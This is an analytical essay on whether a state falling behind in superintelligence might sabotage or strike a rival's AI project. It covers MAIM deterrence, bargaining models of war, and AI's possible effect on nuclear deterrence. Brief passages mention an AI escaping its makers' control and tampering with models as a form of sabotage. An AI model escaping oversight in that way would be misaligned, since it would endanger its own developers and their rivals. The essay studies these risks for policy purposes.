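# What a rival's superhuman AI would threaten: regime survival, primacy, prosperity or military defence

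## The four things a rival's AI could threaten

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and some companies in both countries are trying to build systems that would outperform people at most intellectual work. In the last few years strategists have begun to argue about what would happen if one country got there well ahead of the other. Some of them expect the country that is falling behind to sabotage or even bomb its rival's data centres rather than wait. How likely that is depends on what its leaders think they would lose by waiting. Writers on the subject have four losses in mind, and often mention several in the same sentence: the rulers' hold on power, the country's rank in the world, its prosperity, and its ability to defend itself.

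Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people in every strategically important field. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a country with AGI might gain mainly by spreading it through its economy, and that rivals could probably do the same and keep up. They say superintelligence is the clearer route to a decisive military advantage, but only if military capability leaps ahead very quickly and this undermines a rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

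By most measures, the United States is months ahead of China in AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Caixin Global (2026) reported a figure from Stanford University's AI Index that put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart in performance. The two findings are compatible because the first measures time and the second measures test scores. More recently, the gap seems to have grown. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* puts the leading public American model at 65 points on a composite index and the leading Chinese one at 47. It adds that the lag could reach nine months as Washington tightens its rules on renting out advanced chips and American labs make their models harder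 to copy. The top American labs also have roughly 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that how large a lead must be to feel safe depends less on benchmarks than on what people fear the other side will do.

The two governments are also talking about AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the agreement in September. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for what most people call AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides would compare ways of testing models and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent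 said that presidents Trump and Xi agreed later that month that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this. The talks, as Bessent describes them, are about accidents and misunderstandings and do not cover what either government would do with a large lead.

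### The claim that a rival would attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) started the present debate in *Superintelligence Strategy* by arguing that no great power would let another build superintelligence for itself alone. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect the threatened state to begin with espionage and then covertly sabotage the rival's work, using insiders to tamper with a model or hackers to degrade its training. If that fails, it can launch open cyberattacks on the cooling systems or power plants. The next step is missile strikes on data centres, which they think are probably unnecessary, and the last is threats against things other than AI. Because data centres are big, exposed and very slow to bury, they think sabotage is easy enough that deterrence already exists, and any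 state that seeks sole control of superintelligence must expect to lose the project. They named this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

An attack of this kind is preventive, meaning that a state strikes now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In a pre-emptive attack, a state strikes because it believes the rival is about to attack. American officials were considering a preventive attack in the early 1960s when they thought about crippling China's nuclear programme, which had not yet produced a bomb. Writers on AI often blur the two. Katzke and Futerman, for example, call an attack on an unfinished AI project "preemptive", though a rival cannot be about to attack with an AI it has not finished building.

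*Superintelligence Strategy* relies mainly on sabotage short of missiles, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that AI projects could become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile attack alone, which is far more dangerous to rely on.

The most useful dissection of the argument is by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the United States as the leader for simplicity, while noting that the roles could be swapped, and reduces MAIM to three premises:

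1. China will expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney's credence is about 70 per cent.
2. Expecting that, China will act, and its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. About 60 per cent.
3. Faced with such attacks, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war. About 60 per cent.

Each of the later figures assumes that the premises above it hold, so the probability of the whole chain is the product of the figures, 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6. Delaney finds the strategic logic strong but still gives the whole chain only about a 25% chance.

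He doubts each link for a different reason. China might not expect disaster, because even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise every nuclear weapon, and dozens of surviving warheads would be enough to do the United States severe damage if it attacked. Even if China did expect disaster, it might hold back because it feared escalation or believed it could catch up quickly. And Washington might carry on despite China's threats, either dismissing them as a bluff or moving its AI training underground.

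Delaney uses "near-totally disempowered" to mean that *either* the Chinese Communist Party has lost power entirely *or* China has stopped being a great power. The 70 per cent credence covers both outcomes together, so it is compatible with almost any split between them. Chinese leaders might think a fall in rank quite likely and their own overthrow remote, or the other way round.

The merger matters because Delaney's premises rely on different threats. To explain why China would expect to be disempowered, he mostly cites a runaway American lead in AI, industry and arms. But his main reason for thinking China would act is that Beijing would not trust Washington to respect its sovereignty, given the American record of pursuing regime change. The 60 per cent credence in Chinese action therefore depends heavily on the fear of overthrow. If China's leaders expected only to fall to second rank,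 the claim that they would risk war would need a new argument, and the credence might be considerably lower.

American statements also group different losses together. *2028* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, warns that AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and to alter the balance of power among nations. These harms fall on different people, and a government might fight over one but tolerate the other.

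### Four stakes, four tests

A stake here is what a leader or state expects to lose if the rival gets far ahead in AI and uses its lead. Four stakes are worth separating: regime survival, primacy, prosperity and military defence.

*Regime survival* is the continued rule of the present leaders and political system. A rival can threaten it by invasion or by subversion, which means weakening or overthrowing a government from within, through its people, elites or institutions. *Primacy* is being the strongest state in the international system, with the influence that brings. A rival can threaten *prosperity* in two different ways. It can cut the country off from goods, markets or technology that the country's economy or armed forces cannot do without (economic strangulation), or it can take sales and industries from the country while trade stays open (commercial rivalry). *Military defence* is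 the ability to resist or deter attack. For a nuclear power, its core is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike.

A state can lose some of these four things and keep others. In 1991 the Soviet Communist Party fell and the Soviet Union broke up, ending its status as a superpower. The Russian economy then shrank badly, but Russia kept a nuclear arsenal that nobody could safely attack. Katzke and Futerman point out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written about using AI to gain military superiority that leads to an "eternal 1991". Readers in Moscow and Beijing could take that as a threat to any of the four.

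A stake is also distinct from the route by which AI could threaten it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and knock-on effects in politics. Faster growth alone could help a rival gain primacy, compete commercially and eventually strengthen its army. CNAS cautions that none of this is automatic, since a state with AGI would still have to find uses for it that work and are worth the cost.

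Four questions help to distinguish the stakes: who suffers (the leader, the regime or the whole country), how fast the loss arrives, whether the loser can reverse it, and whether the rival must choose to inflict it or it follows from the lead itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the claim that powerful AI would let the United States shift the balance of power dramatically in its favour, though it says this may not be technically possible. If it is, the fourth question matters for diplomacy, because American restraint can spare America's rivals only the losses that America would have to inflict on purpose.

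| Stake | Who suffers | How fast | Reversible? | Must the rival choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime survival | Leaders and ruling party first; the country may carry on | Slow erosion, then possibly a collapse within days | Hardly ever, for the people who fell | Usually, though foreign ideas can spread without a plan |
| Primacy | The state's standing; ordinary citizens may barely notice | Years or decades | Sometimes, by catching up | No |
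| Prosperity | Firms and households, then the government | Strangulation in weeks or months; commercial decline over years | Often, with new suppliers or industries | Strangulation yes, commercial rivalry no |
| Military defence | Everyone, leaders included | Possibly sudden | Only if there is time to build a counter | Not for the exposure; yes for an attack |

The answers are rough, but they show why "survival" is too vague a word for what a rival's AI might threaten. They do not establish how large a loss must be before fighting is better than any deal on offer, which is a question for the bargaining model of war.

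An AI that escaped its makers' control would be a different danger, because it would threaten the country that built it as well as that country's rivals. A rival state might attack to prevent such an escape even if it trusted the other government completely.

### Hard cases

**A near-perfect missile shield.** Hendrycks and colleagues list a missile defence that removes an adversary's ability to strike back among the "superweapons" AI might produce. Nobody has come close to building one, and the American attempt of the 1980s, the Strategic Defense Initiative, failed to produce an impermeable defence. If AI made such a shield possible, its builder could sincerely call it defensive, and the country facing it would lose no territory or citizens on the day it began to work. But that country's leaders and population would lose the protection that the threat of retaliation had given them, even if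 the builder had made no hostile decision. The builder could then choose to exploit that loss by attack or by blackmail, and could aim the blackmail at the regime, at trade or at anything else.

The shield would therefore take away military defence first, and the other losses would follow. Whether the loss can be reversed depends on time, because a rival that saw the shield coming could build more missiles, or weapons that go round it. The superpowers saw this problem and limited such defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers, among other questions, whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or would mainly put destructive power into more hands.

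**Uncensored, persuasive chatbots.** If an American chatbot that argued well and would discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown reached hundreds of millions of Chinese users, it would slowly weaken the Communist Party's hold on power without affecting China's territory, income or missiles. The Party could block the service early on, but it could not easily undo what people had already come to believe. If the Party lost power, it would be unlikely to regain it.

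Beijing might be unable to tell whether Washington was using the chatbot deliberately for subversion or a company had released a product that people liked. Such a chatbot would also need neither superintelligence nor a large lead, so the case falls outside most of the MAIM argument, which concerns weapons and dominance. A Chinese chatbot would pose a smaller threat to the American regime. It could end a president's career by turning voters against them, but the American system replaces presidents anyway. It would threaten the regime only if it damaged elections or the constitution.

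**A cut-off of AI services** would harm a country that runs its banks, hospitals and supply lines on a rival's AI. The whole economy would suffer within hours. A cut-off is useful for coercion because the rival alone decides whether to impose it and can reverse it just as quickly. The damage would depend on what the country could use instead. A country whose own models were seven months behind would lose some quality and a lot of convenience. One with no models of its own might be unable to keep its economy running, and if its armed forces relied on the same service, its military defence would suffer too.

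A milder version is happening with chips. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced ones to China while licensing some others. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has delayed its releases because it lacks chips. Another Chinese lab, DeepSeek, is moving its software to Huawei chips. Such a loss is reversible, at least while substitutes are available.

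**A rival that grows much richer.** Hendrycks and colleagues expect that countries with more AI chips could outcompete others economically, since AI turns capital into labour. Take two economies of equal size, one growing at 3 per cent a year and the other, thanks to AI, at 15. After ten years the slower economy has grown by about a third, and the faster one is three times its size. People in the slower country are better off than before, perhaps partly because they trade with the richer one. In this example the rival's growth threatens the slower country's primacy rather than its prosperity, unless the rival's firms wipe out industries that the slower country cannot replace.

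The richer state has only chosen to grow, and it may have good reason to leave the other alone. Delaney notes that a confrontation could divert resources from its boom and reduce its gains from trade. But it can also spend its new wealth on its military. At some point the poorer state's loss of rank becomes a loss of military defence, and no particular year of growth marks the change. Delaney sees the same difficulty with AI projects, which have no definite point at which they become dangerous enough to attack. If the poorer state's government waits for clear proof of the military danger, it may be too late to do much about it, but if it acts earlier, it risks war over its rival's growth rate.

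## How large a loss makes war worth risking

Every side in a war loses lives and money, including the winner. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that two governments could have avoided these losses by agreeing beforehand to whatever terms they end up with after the war. A government's expectation that it would gain more than it lost therefore doesn't fully explain why it fought. One also has to explain why the two sides could not find a deal that both preferred to fighting.

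Fearon's model has two states, A and B, dividing something worth 1 in total, such as a territory that both claim. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB. A can therefore expect p − cA from fighting and will refuse any smaller share. B can expect 1 − p − cB, so B will refuse any deal that gives A more than p + cB. Both states prefer any split that gives A between p − cA and p + cB to war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and it exists as long as war costs both sides something. In his example, two players can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

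The costs of war in this model, cA and cB, are relative to what each state could win. If two states have little to gain from each other, these costs are high even if a war would do little damage. The range of acceptable deals is therefore wide when the stake is small and narrow when it is large. But a narrow range still contains a deal, so a large stake cannot explain a war by itself. Something has to stop the two sides from reaching a deal, and Fearon thinks there are only two plausible explanations.

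One is that each government has private information about its own strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff. If both players in the $100 game are sure they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. Talking may not resolve this. Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders knew that their army was better than the Russians thought. The Russians would not have believed them if they had said so, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

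AI gives governments a lot to hide. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, observes that satellites can show how large a rival's data centres are but not which algorithms run inside them. More will be hidden once developers start keeping their best models to themselves for longer. He thinks that more shared knowledge would probably make war less likely, though a government that learned more about a rival's AI might become more frightened. Britain's entry into war in 1939 is a precedent for this worry. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain had become more certain about Hitler's aims and had learned that it would rather fight him than give him what he wanted.

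### Deals that the stronger side would break

Fearon's other explanation for war is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when the two governments know everything about each other. A rising state would like to promise that it will stay moderate once it is strong, because the promise might prevent an attack while it is weak, but nobody can hold it to the promise later. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, and it may attack even if it does not expect an invasion. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to raise the price, whatever Saddam Hussein's intentions were.

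Powell works out how large a change in power has to be to make war worth risking. To illustrate his model, suppose two equally strong states divide 100 units of income a year, and a war would permanently destroy a tenth of that income. One state's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 50 to 80 per cent. If the other state fights now, it has an even chance of winning 90 a year, which is worth 45 a year on average. If it waits, the most the rising state can do is hand over all 100 in the first year. After that, the rising state could expect 72 a year from fighting (80 per cent of 90), so it will accept nothing less, which leaves the other state with 28. Over five years or more, the other state can therefore expect a higher total income from fighting at the start. Both states would prefer a permanent equal split to this war, but the rising state would break the agreement as soon as it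 could.

In general, if the states care enough about the future, they will fight when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that a war destroys. In the example, 0.3 × 0.9 is 0.27, well above 0.1. Speed matters as well as size. A state that rises slowly has many years in which it can make concessions while it is still weak, whereas one that leaps ahead has hardly any.

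If two states start with equal chances of winning a war, the rising one can improve its chance by at most 0.5. Under this condition, even that shift would not justify a war that destroys more than a third of what they are fighting over. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, so Powell's model, taken at face value, suggests that two nuclear powers should not deliberately fight a major war over any lead, in AI or anything else.

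But the model assumes that war will be just as destructive after the shift as before it, which is why the rising state in the example settles for 72 and leaves the other 28. A state with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it can get its way against every rival and stay in that position, might be able to win a war with almost no losses of its own. It could then demand everything, and its rival would have much less reason to wait. Delaney similarly argues that, by definition, nobody could force such a state to keep a treaty. But he thinks other countries would far prefer a rival's superintelligence to risking a nuclear war if its owner could somehow guarantee to share the wealth and leave them alone.

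Two sides cannot easily split the question of who governs a country, but they may still be able to bargain over a regime's survival. Fearon mostly doubts that such indivisible issues rule out a bargain, and his examples include the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War. Governments can pay each other, trade one issue for another, or even draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. Powell adds that even when an issue is truly indivisible, there is an agreement both sides would prefer to war, but they cannot commit themselves to keeping it. So a ruling party might accept a rival's promise to leave it in power if it could trust the promise, which is again a commitment problem.

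### A rough test for an attack

Fearon and Powell compare bargaining with going to war. A leader who is thinking of attacking a rival's AI project has a slightly different choice, because the attack might fail, and it might not lead to a war at all. As an illustration, suppose that the leader attacks only if

s × q × u × L > w × W

where

- s is the chance that the attack stops the project,
- q is the chance, as the leader sees it, that the rival's lead would be decisive,
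- u is the chance that the rival would use the lead to inflict the loss,
- L is the size of the loss,
- w is the chance that the attack starts a major war,
- W is the cost of that war.

The left side is the expected loss that the attack prevents, and the right side is the expected cost of the war it might start. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the numbers below are invented.

If a missile strike has an even chance of stopping the project (s = 0.5) and a one in ten chance of starting a major war (w = 0.1), and leaders rate the harm from that war at 100, the strike is worth the risk only when q × u × L exceeds 20. Leaders who think their own overthrow would be as bad as the war (L = 100) should strike if q × u is above 0.2. It would be 0.25, for example, if they thought the rival's lead was 50 per cent likely to be decisive and the rival was 50 per cent likely to use it against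 them. Leaders who expected to lose only primacy, and rated that loss at 20, should not strike even if they were certain of losing it.

Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war. If w is 0.02 and everything else stays the same, q × u × L only has to exceed 4, so a loss of primacy can justify sabotage once q × u is above 0.2. Smaller stakes can justify only the less dangerous kinds of attack.

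| Attack | s | w | W | q × u × L must exceed | q × u needed if the regime would fall (L = 100) | q × u needed if primacy would be lost (L = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strike | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 20 | above 0.2 | more than certainty |
| Covert sabotage | 0.5 | 0.02 | 100 | 4 | above 0.04 | above 0.2 |
| Covert sabotage that usually fails | 0.1 | 0.02 | 100 | 20 | above 0.2 | more than certainty |
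| Missile strike, if war is five times as bad | 0.5 | 0.1 | 500 | 100 | more than certainty | more than certainty |

The last row gives a serious reason to doubt the first. Setting W at 100 assumes that leaders regard a major war as no worse than losing power. If they think a nuclear war would be five times as bad, which does not seem unreasonable, then even the certain fall of the regime does not justify a one in ten chance of such a war. The value of 20 for primacy is just as arbitrary. A government that set it at 60 would launch the missile strike once q × u exceeded one third, and u would matter little, since a rival can take first place just by growing.

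People who have studied the question disagree about q, the chance that a country which builds superintelligence alone would then gain a decisive advantage. Delaney puts it at more than 50 per cent. A reader who replied under his article put it below 10 per cent, because undermining a rival's nuclear deterrent is so hard. If q is 0.5, a regime that fears overthrow should launch the missile strike if u is above 0.4. If q is 0.1, it should never launch the strike, although sabotage would still make sense if u were above 0.4. Most of the disagreement about whether AI could lead to a deliberate war between great powers is about the value of q.

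Small changes in u can also matter when a government is close to its threshold. Patell and Guest think that restraint by the leading state might keep its rivals' concern just below the level at which they would attack, provided the rivals were unsure about its power and intentions to begin with.

The risk of war, w, should include only what the attack adds, so leaders who already expect war have a lower threshold for attacking. If they believe that waiting carries a 5 per cent chance of the same war, a strike that carries a 10 per cent chance adds only 5 percentage points, and the threshold for the missile strike falls from 20 to 10.

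Sabotage appears to carry a small loss in the table because it happens only once there. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by harming the other, whatever the other does. Cooperation would give the two countries the most growth, but in the basic model they end up sabotaging each other. The prospect of "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry even less stable, while shared dangers such as an uncontrolled AI could create conditions for cooperation.

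Suppose a country carried out ten acts of sabotage, each with a 2 per cent chance of starting a major war. The chance of at least one starting such a war would be about 18 per cent, nearly twice the risk of the missile strike. A government could find each act worth the risk and still run a total risk it would have refused at the start.

At best, the inequality can identify situations in which an attack is a real possibility. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He compared explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

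### Nuclear crises as auctions

So far w has been a fixed number, but it depends on whether the state under attack decides to retaliate. In an essay on AGI for Perry World House and RAND, Fearon compares intense conflicts between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, in which size, strength and skill decided the outcome. The stronger side could win even if it cared less about the matter in dispute. He writes that nuclear weapons made these conflicts more like auctions. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise the risk of nuclear war, or even use a few weapons, and the other side has to match this or give way. This assumes that neither side can disarm the other first, and Fearon doubts that AGI would make that possible.

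In such an auction, the balance of interests, meaning which side cares more, counts at least as much as the balance of conventional forces. On the invented scale above, a government that would lose 20 by backing down should not accept more than a 20 per cent chance of a war that costs 100, while one that would lose 100 could accept a chance close to 100 per cent. Fearon gives the example of North Korea. Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than the United States, China or South Korea cares about removing him, so their far larger economies and armies give them little leverage over him.

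The same reasoning applies to an attack on an AI project. If the attacker fears being overthrown and the project's owner only hopes to get richer, the owner may well absorb the damage and negotiate, which would mean a low value of w. But if the owner also believes that its survival depends on finishing first, both sides will keep escalating. Fearon notes that the risk of nuclear war rises with how much the states care about what is at issue. Delaney's estimate of how likely Washington is to back down is in effect a guess about the balance of interests.

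Governments also have a strong incentive to exaggerate how much they care, which raises the problem of private information again. The side with more at stake will not necessarily win if its rival thinks it is bluffing.

### What leaders believe

In the inequality, q is a belief that may be wrong. The political scientist Karl Mueller's central argument in an essay for Perry World House and RAND is that the risk of war depends less on how fast AGI is really approaching and what it will really do than on what leaders expect. Suppose the true chance that a rival's lead will be decisive is 5 per cent, the chance that the rival will use it is 50 per cent, and the regime's fall would be a loss of 100. The expected loss is then 2.5, far below the 20 that would justify the missile strike. A leader who wrongly puts the chance of a decisive lead at 50 per cent calculates an expected loss of 25 and attacks.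 A government can also underestimate the chance and ignore a real threat.

Mueller therefore advises the country in the lead not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces. He is not very hopeful about this, because the American government has little say compared with companies that need to attract investors.

There are reasons to expect q and the other terms on the left side to be low. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and that destroying a rival's AI programme might not be feasible anyway. The AI talks between Washington and Beijing slightly weaken the first point. Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, expecting to make better use of it. It would then want spies inside American laboratories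 and have little reason to attack them. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company, which would lower u.

Mueller thinks major wars between great powers will remain the easiest to deter, because their harm is so obvious and leaders tend to avoid large risks they can see. He is more worried about small, deniable attacks. An attacker who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation. But an attack subtle enough to hide may not achieve much, so a low w often comes with a low s. The third row of the table shows this case, where sabotage that usually fails has to meet the same threshold as a missile strike.

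### Leaders who gamble

The inequality describes a leader who weighs gains and losses by their averages, but experiments suggest that people do not weigh them this way. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble had the larger expected loss, 3,200 pounds, but 92 per cent chose it. Prospect theory, which they built on results like this, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and will often gamble to escape a certain loss.

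The political scientists Jack Levy and Rose McDermott brought the theory into the study of foreign policy. McDermott used it to explain why Jimmy Carter, a generally cautious president, approved the risky attempt in 1980 to rescue the American hostages in Tehran. He was already losing, at home and abroad, and the rescue offered a chance to recover his earlier position. Leaders who were sure that a rival's AI would ruin them might reason the same way and launch an attack that fails the test above.

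The curves that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to their subjects' choices in 1992 allow a rough estimate of how much difference this would make. If a leader feels losses as those subjects did, the certain loss that justifies the missile strike falls from 20 to between 15 and 16. But the subjects also gave too much weight to small chances of a large loss, which is one reason people buy insurance. They treated a 10 per cent chance as if it were about 17 per cent, and that effect alone would raise the threshold to about 34. So when an attack carries a small chance of nuclear war, prospect theory clearly predicts one only if leaders regard the loss from waiting as practically certain. They are unlikely to see a rival's AI lead that way if nobody can foresee its effects.

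Levy himself had doubts about applying the results to states. People in a laboratory know the odds, play for modest or imaginary sums and decide alone, whereas leaders have to guess the odds and decide in groups over weeks or months. A leader's reference point is also hard to identify from outside. A government that has long expected to become the world's leading power may see second place as a loss even if it has never been first. If historians infer the reference point from the decision itself, the theory can fit any decision. And a gamble to avoid a loss may simply have been the better bet, in which case it is not evidence for prospect theory.

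Fearon assumes in his model that leaders do not enjoy risk. He compares those who do to compulsive gamblers, who would eventually lose both state and regime. He doubts that there have been many such leaders, though Hitler may have been one.

### When the ruler's loss is not the country's

The people who decide on a war may not be the ones who suffer its losses. Fearon says this is very important in practice but leaves it out, because he is asking whether war can make sense for a state that acts as one person. Powell includes a version of it, in which a ruling faction keeps most of the country's wealth while it holds power but must leave a smaller share to its opponents.

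In an example with invented numbers, two countries are in dispute over 100 units of wealth. The rulers of one keep 90 per cent of whatever their country gets if they stay in power, and 10 per cent if they fall. Their country has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, which would destroy a tenth of the wealth. War is therefore worth 54 units to the country, while the best deal its rival would offer is worth 64, so the country should take the deal.

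The rulers, however, have only a 40 per cent chance of staying in power if they accept, and the deal is worth about 27 to them. If they fight and win, that chance rises to 90 per cent, and war is worth about 44 to them even after allowing for the chance of defeat. The rival would not be willing to make any offer that could persuade them.

In terms of the earlier inequality, the rulers' L is much larger than the country's. If a superintelligence threatened only the ruling party and left the country as rich and well defended as before, preventing it might be worth a considerable risk of war to the rulers but no risk to most citizens. The rulers' W may also be smaller than the country's if they expect to be safe in a bunker during the war.

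This works only if fighting improves the rulers' chances of keeping power. A leader who expects a failed attack to bring him down will be more cautious than his country's interests require, and some leaders have good reason to expect this, given what has happened to others who lost wars. Covert sabotage appeals to such a leader because he is unlikely to lose his job over a failure that his public never hears about.

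## Could an AI lead disarm a nuclear power?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant the ability to create a single permanent world government and use it to "dictate the future", whether or not anyone chose to do so. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale proposes a narrower test, under which a state has the advantage if it can stop every rival from developing stronger technology while its own keeps improving, and would plausibly be willing to. By Bostrom's definition, the United States may have had this advantage in the late 1940s, when it alone had atomic bombs and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers argued for a preventive war, but no president was willing to start one, so the United States did not meet Pimpale's test.

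A state that wanted this kind of advantage over a nuclear power today would have to deal with the threat of retaliation. That threat works if the victim's leaders can order a counter-attack, enough weapons survive to carry it out, and the damage would be more than the attacker could bear. A disarming first strike leaves the victim too few usable nuclear weapons to do unacceptable damage in return. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three routes open to the attacker: destroying the weapons, cutting the links between the weapons and the people who command them, or shooting down whatever the victim launched in reply.

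The boldest claim for AI is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a country with a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, and that a few months might be enough if progress were very fast. In his scenario, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons inside the enemy's borders, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

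*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more modest case that doesn't depend on superintelligence or robots. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design and engineering work on military hardware and cut its cost tenfold. The leading country could then afford satellites, drones and interceptors in numbers that are far too expensive now.

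There are three separate claims: that a disarming strike would work, that an attacker could be confident beforehand that it would work, and that the target would fear it. A government can fear a strike that would fail.

### Silos and mobile launchers

Most nuclear weapons are easy to find in peacetime. Silos, bomber bases and submarine ports don't move, and Russia and China normally keep their truck-mounted missiles in garrisons. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, because the attacker would only have to search for a handful of submarines at sea.

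Strategists were making this argument long before the current interest in AI. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press worked out how the United States might disarm Russia in a surprise attack, using about 2,890 warheads against 799 targets. They doubted that Russia's leaders could understand what was happening and order a response in less than 15 minutes. In 2017 they argued that greater accuracy was making such attacks easier and, by allowing smaller warheads, less deadly for civilians. Pimpale thinks AI could reduce the expected deaths much further, from millions to tens of thousands. A lower death toll might make a government more willing to attack, though it would not help the government find the weapons.

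In a crisis, Russian and Chinese launchers would leave their garrisons and hide. An attacker could track them with a large group of radar satellites, which can detect trucks at night and through cloud, and use AI to compare the images. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of a system like this in 2028. Pimpale thinks a government could build such a system today without any AI advantage.

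The countermeasures are cheap. The defender can cover remote roads with metal mesh to block radar and cloth to block cameras, and send out decoy trucks. Pimpale estimates this would take a few months at most, whereas the attacker would need years to put up the satellites. The defender would be in serious trouble only if it did not know that the satellites could track its launchers. Over time, though, the attacker might learn to detect exhaust fumes leaking from the tunnels, and the defender would have to seal the tunnels or switch to electric trucks. It would end up with something like the expensive shelters that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and then abandoned.

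### Submarines

Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, and the sounds that travel far enough to be useful are mixed with a lot of other noise. Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another underwater. An attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same time, because a single one can carry up to 200 warheads.

AI might help detect submarines by combining signals too faint to mean much separately, such as sounds, small magnetic disturbances and traces of a wake on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow each submarine. Pimpale admits that no detection method would be enough alone and that several have hard physical limits. Satellite lasers, for example, can find a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface but cannot penetrate cloud or sea ice.

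Submarines can become vulnerable for a time, as they did during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s the United States could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. That ability seems to have faded. In 2018 a retired American naval intelligence officer doubted that the US Navy could reliably find even Chinese missile submarines in a crisis, though experts consider them noisier than Russian ones.

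A country that feared for its submarines could play recordings of them underwater to confuse an enemy's sensors, or guard the waters where they patrol, as China and Russia already do. In the essay for Perry World House and RAND, Fearon relays a suggestion to put the submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, where enemy submarines could not follow. A study by Tom Stefanick, which both Pimpale and Winter-Levy cite, concludes that missile submarines will probably remain a reliable means of retaliation for the next 20 years.

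Pimpale is less sure, because the defender might not have time to respond. A country with a large enough AI lead might build a useful surveillance system in two to four years, while a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven, even with AI doing most of the design. The defender therefore needs early notice most for submarines. Some of the defender's other responses would be quicker, but none would be as quick as putting up mesh over a road.

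### Command and control

An attacker could try to stop the order to use nuclear weapons instead of destroying every weapon. To retaliate, a country has to detect the attack, inform its leaders, decide on a response and send instructions to the crews. If AI helped the attacker find software flaws, jam communications or track leaders' movements, any of these steps might fail or take too long.

Pimpale expects such an attack mostly to cause delay. It might keep silo missiles on the ground until warheads destroyed them, but buried cables make silos hard to cut off, and submarine crews probably have instructions for what to do if headquarters goes silent. Fearon similarly argues that disabled communications can be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim restored contact.

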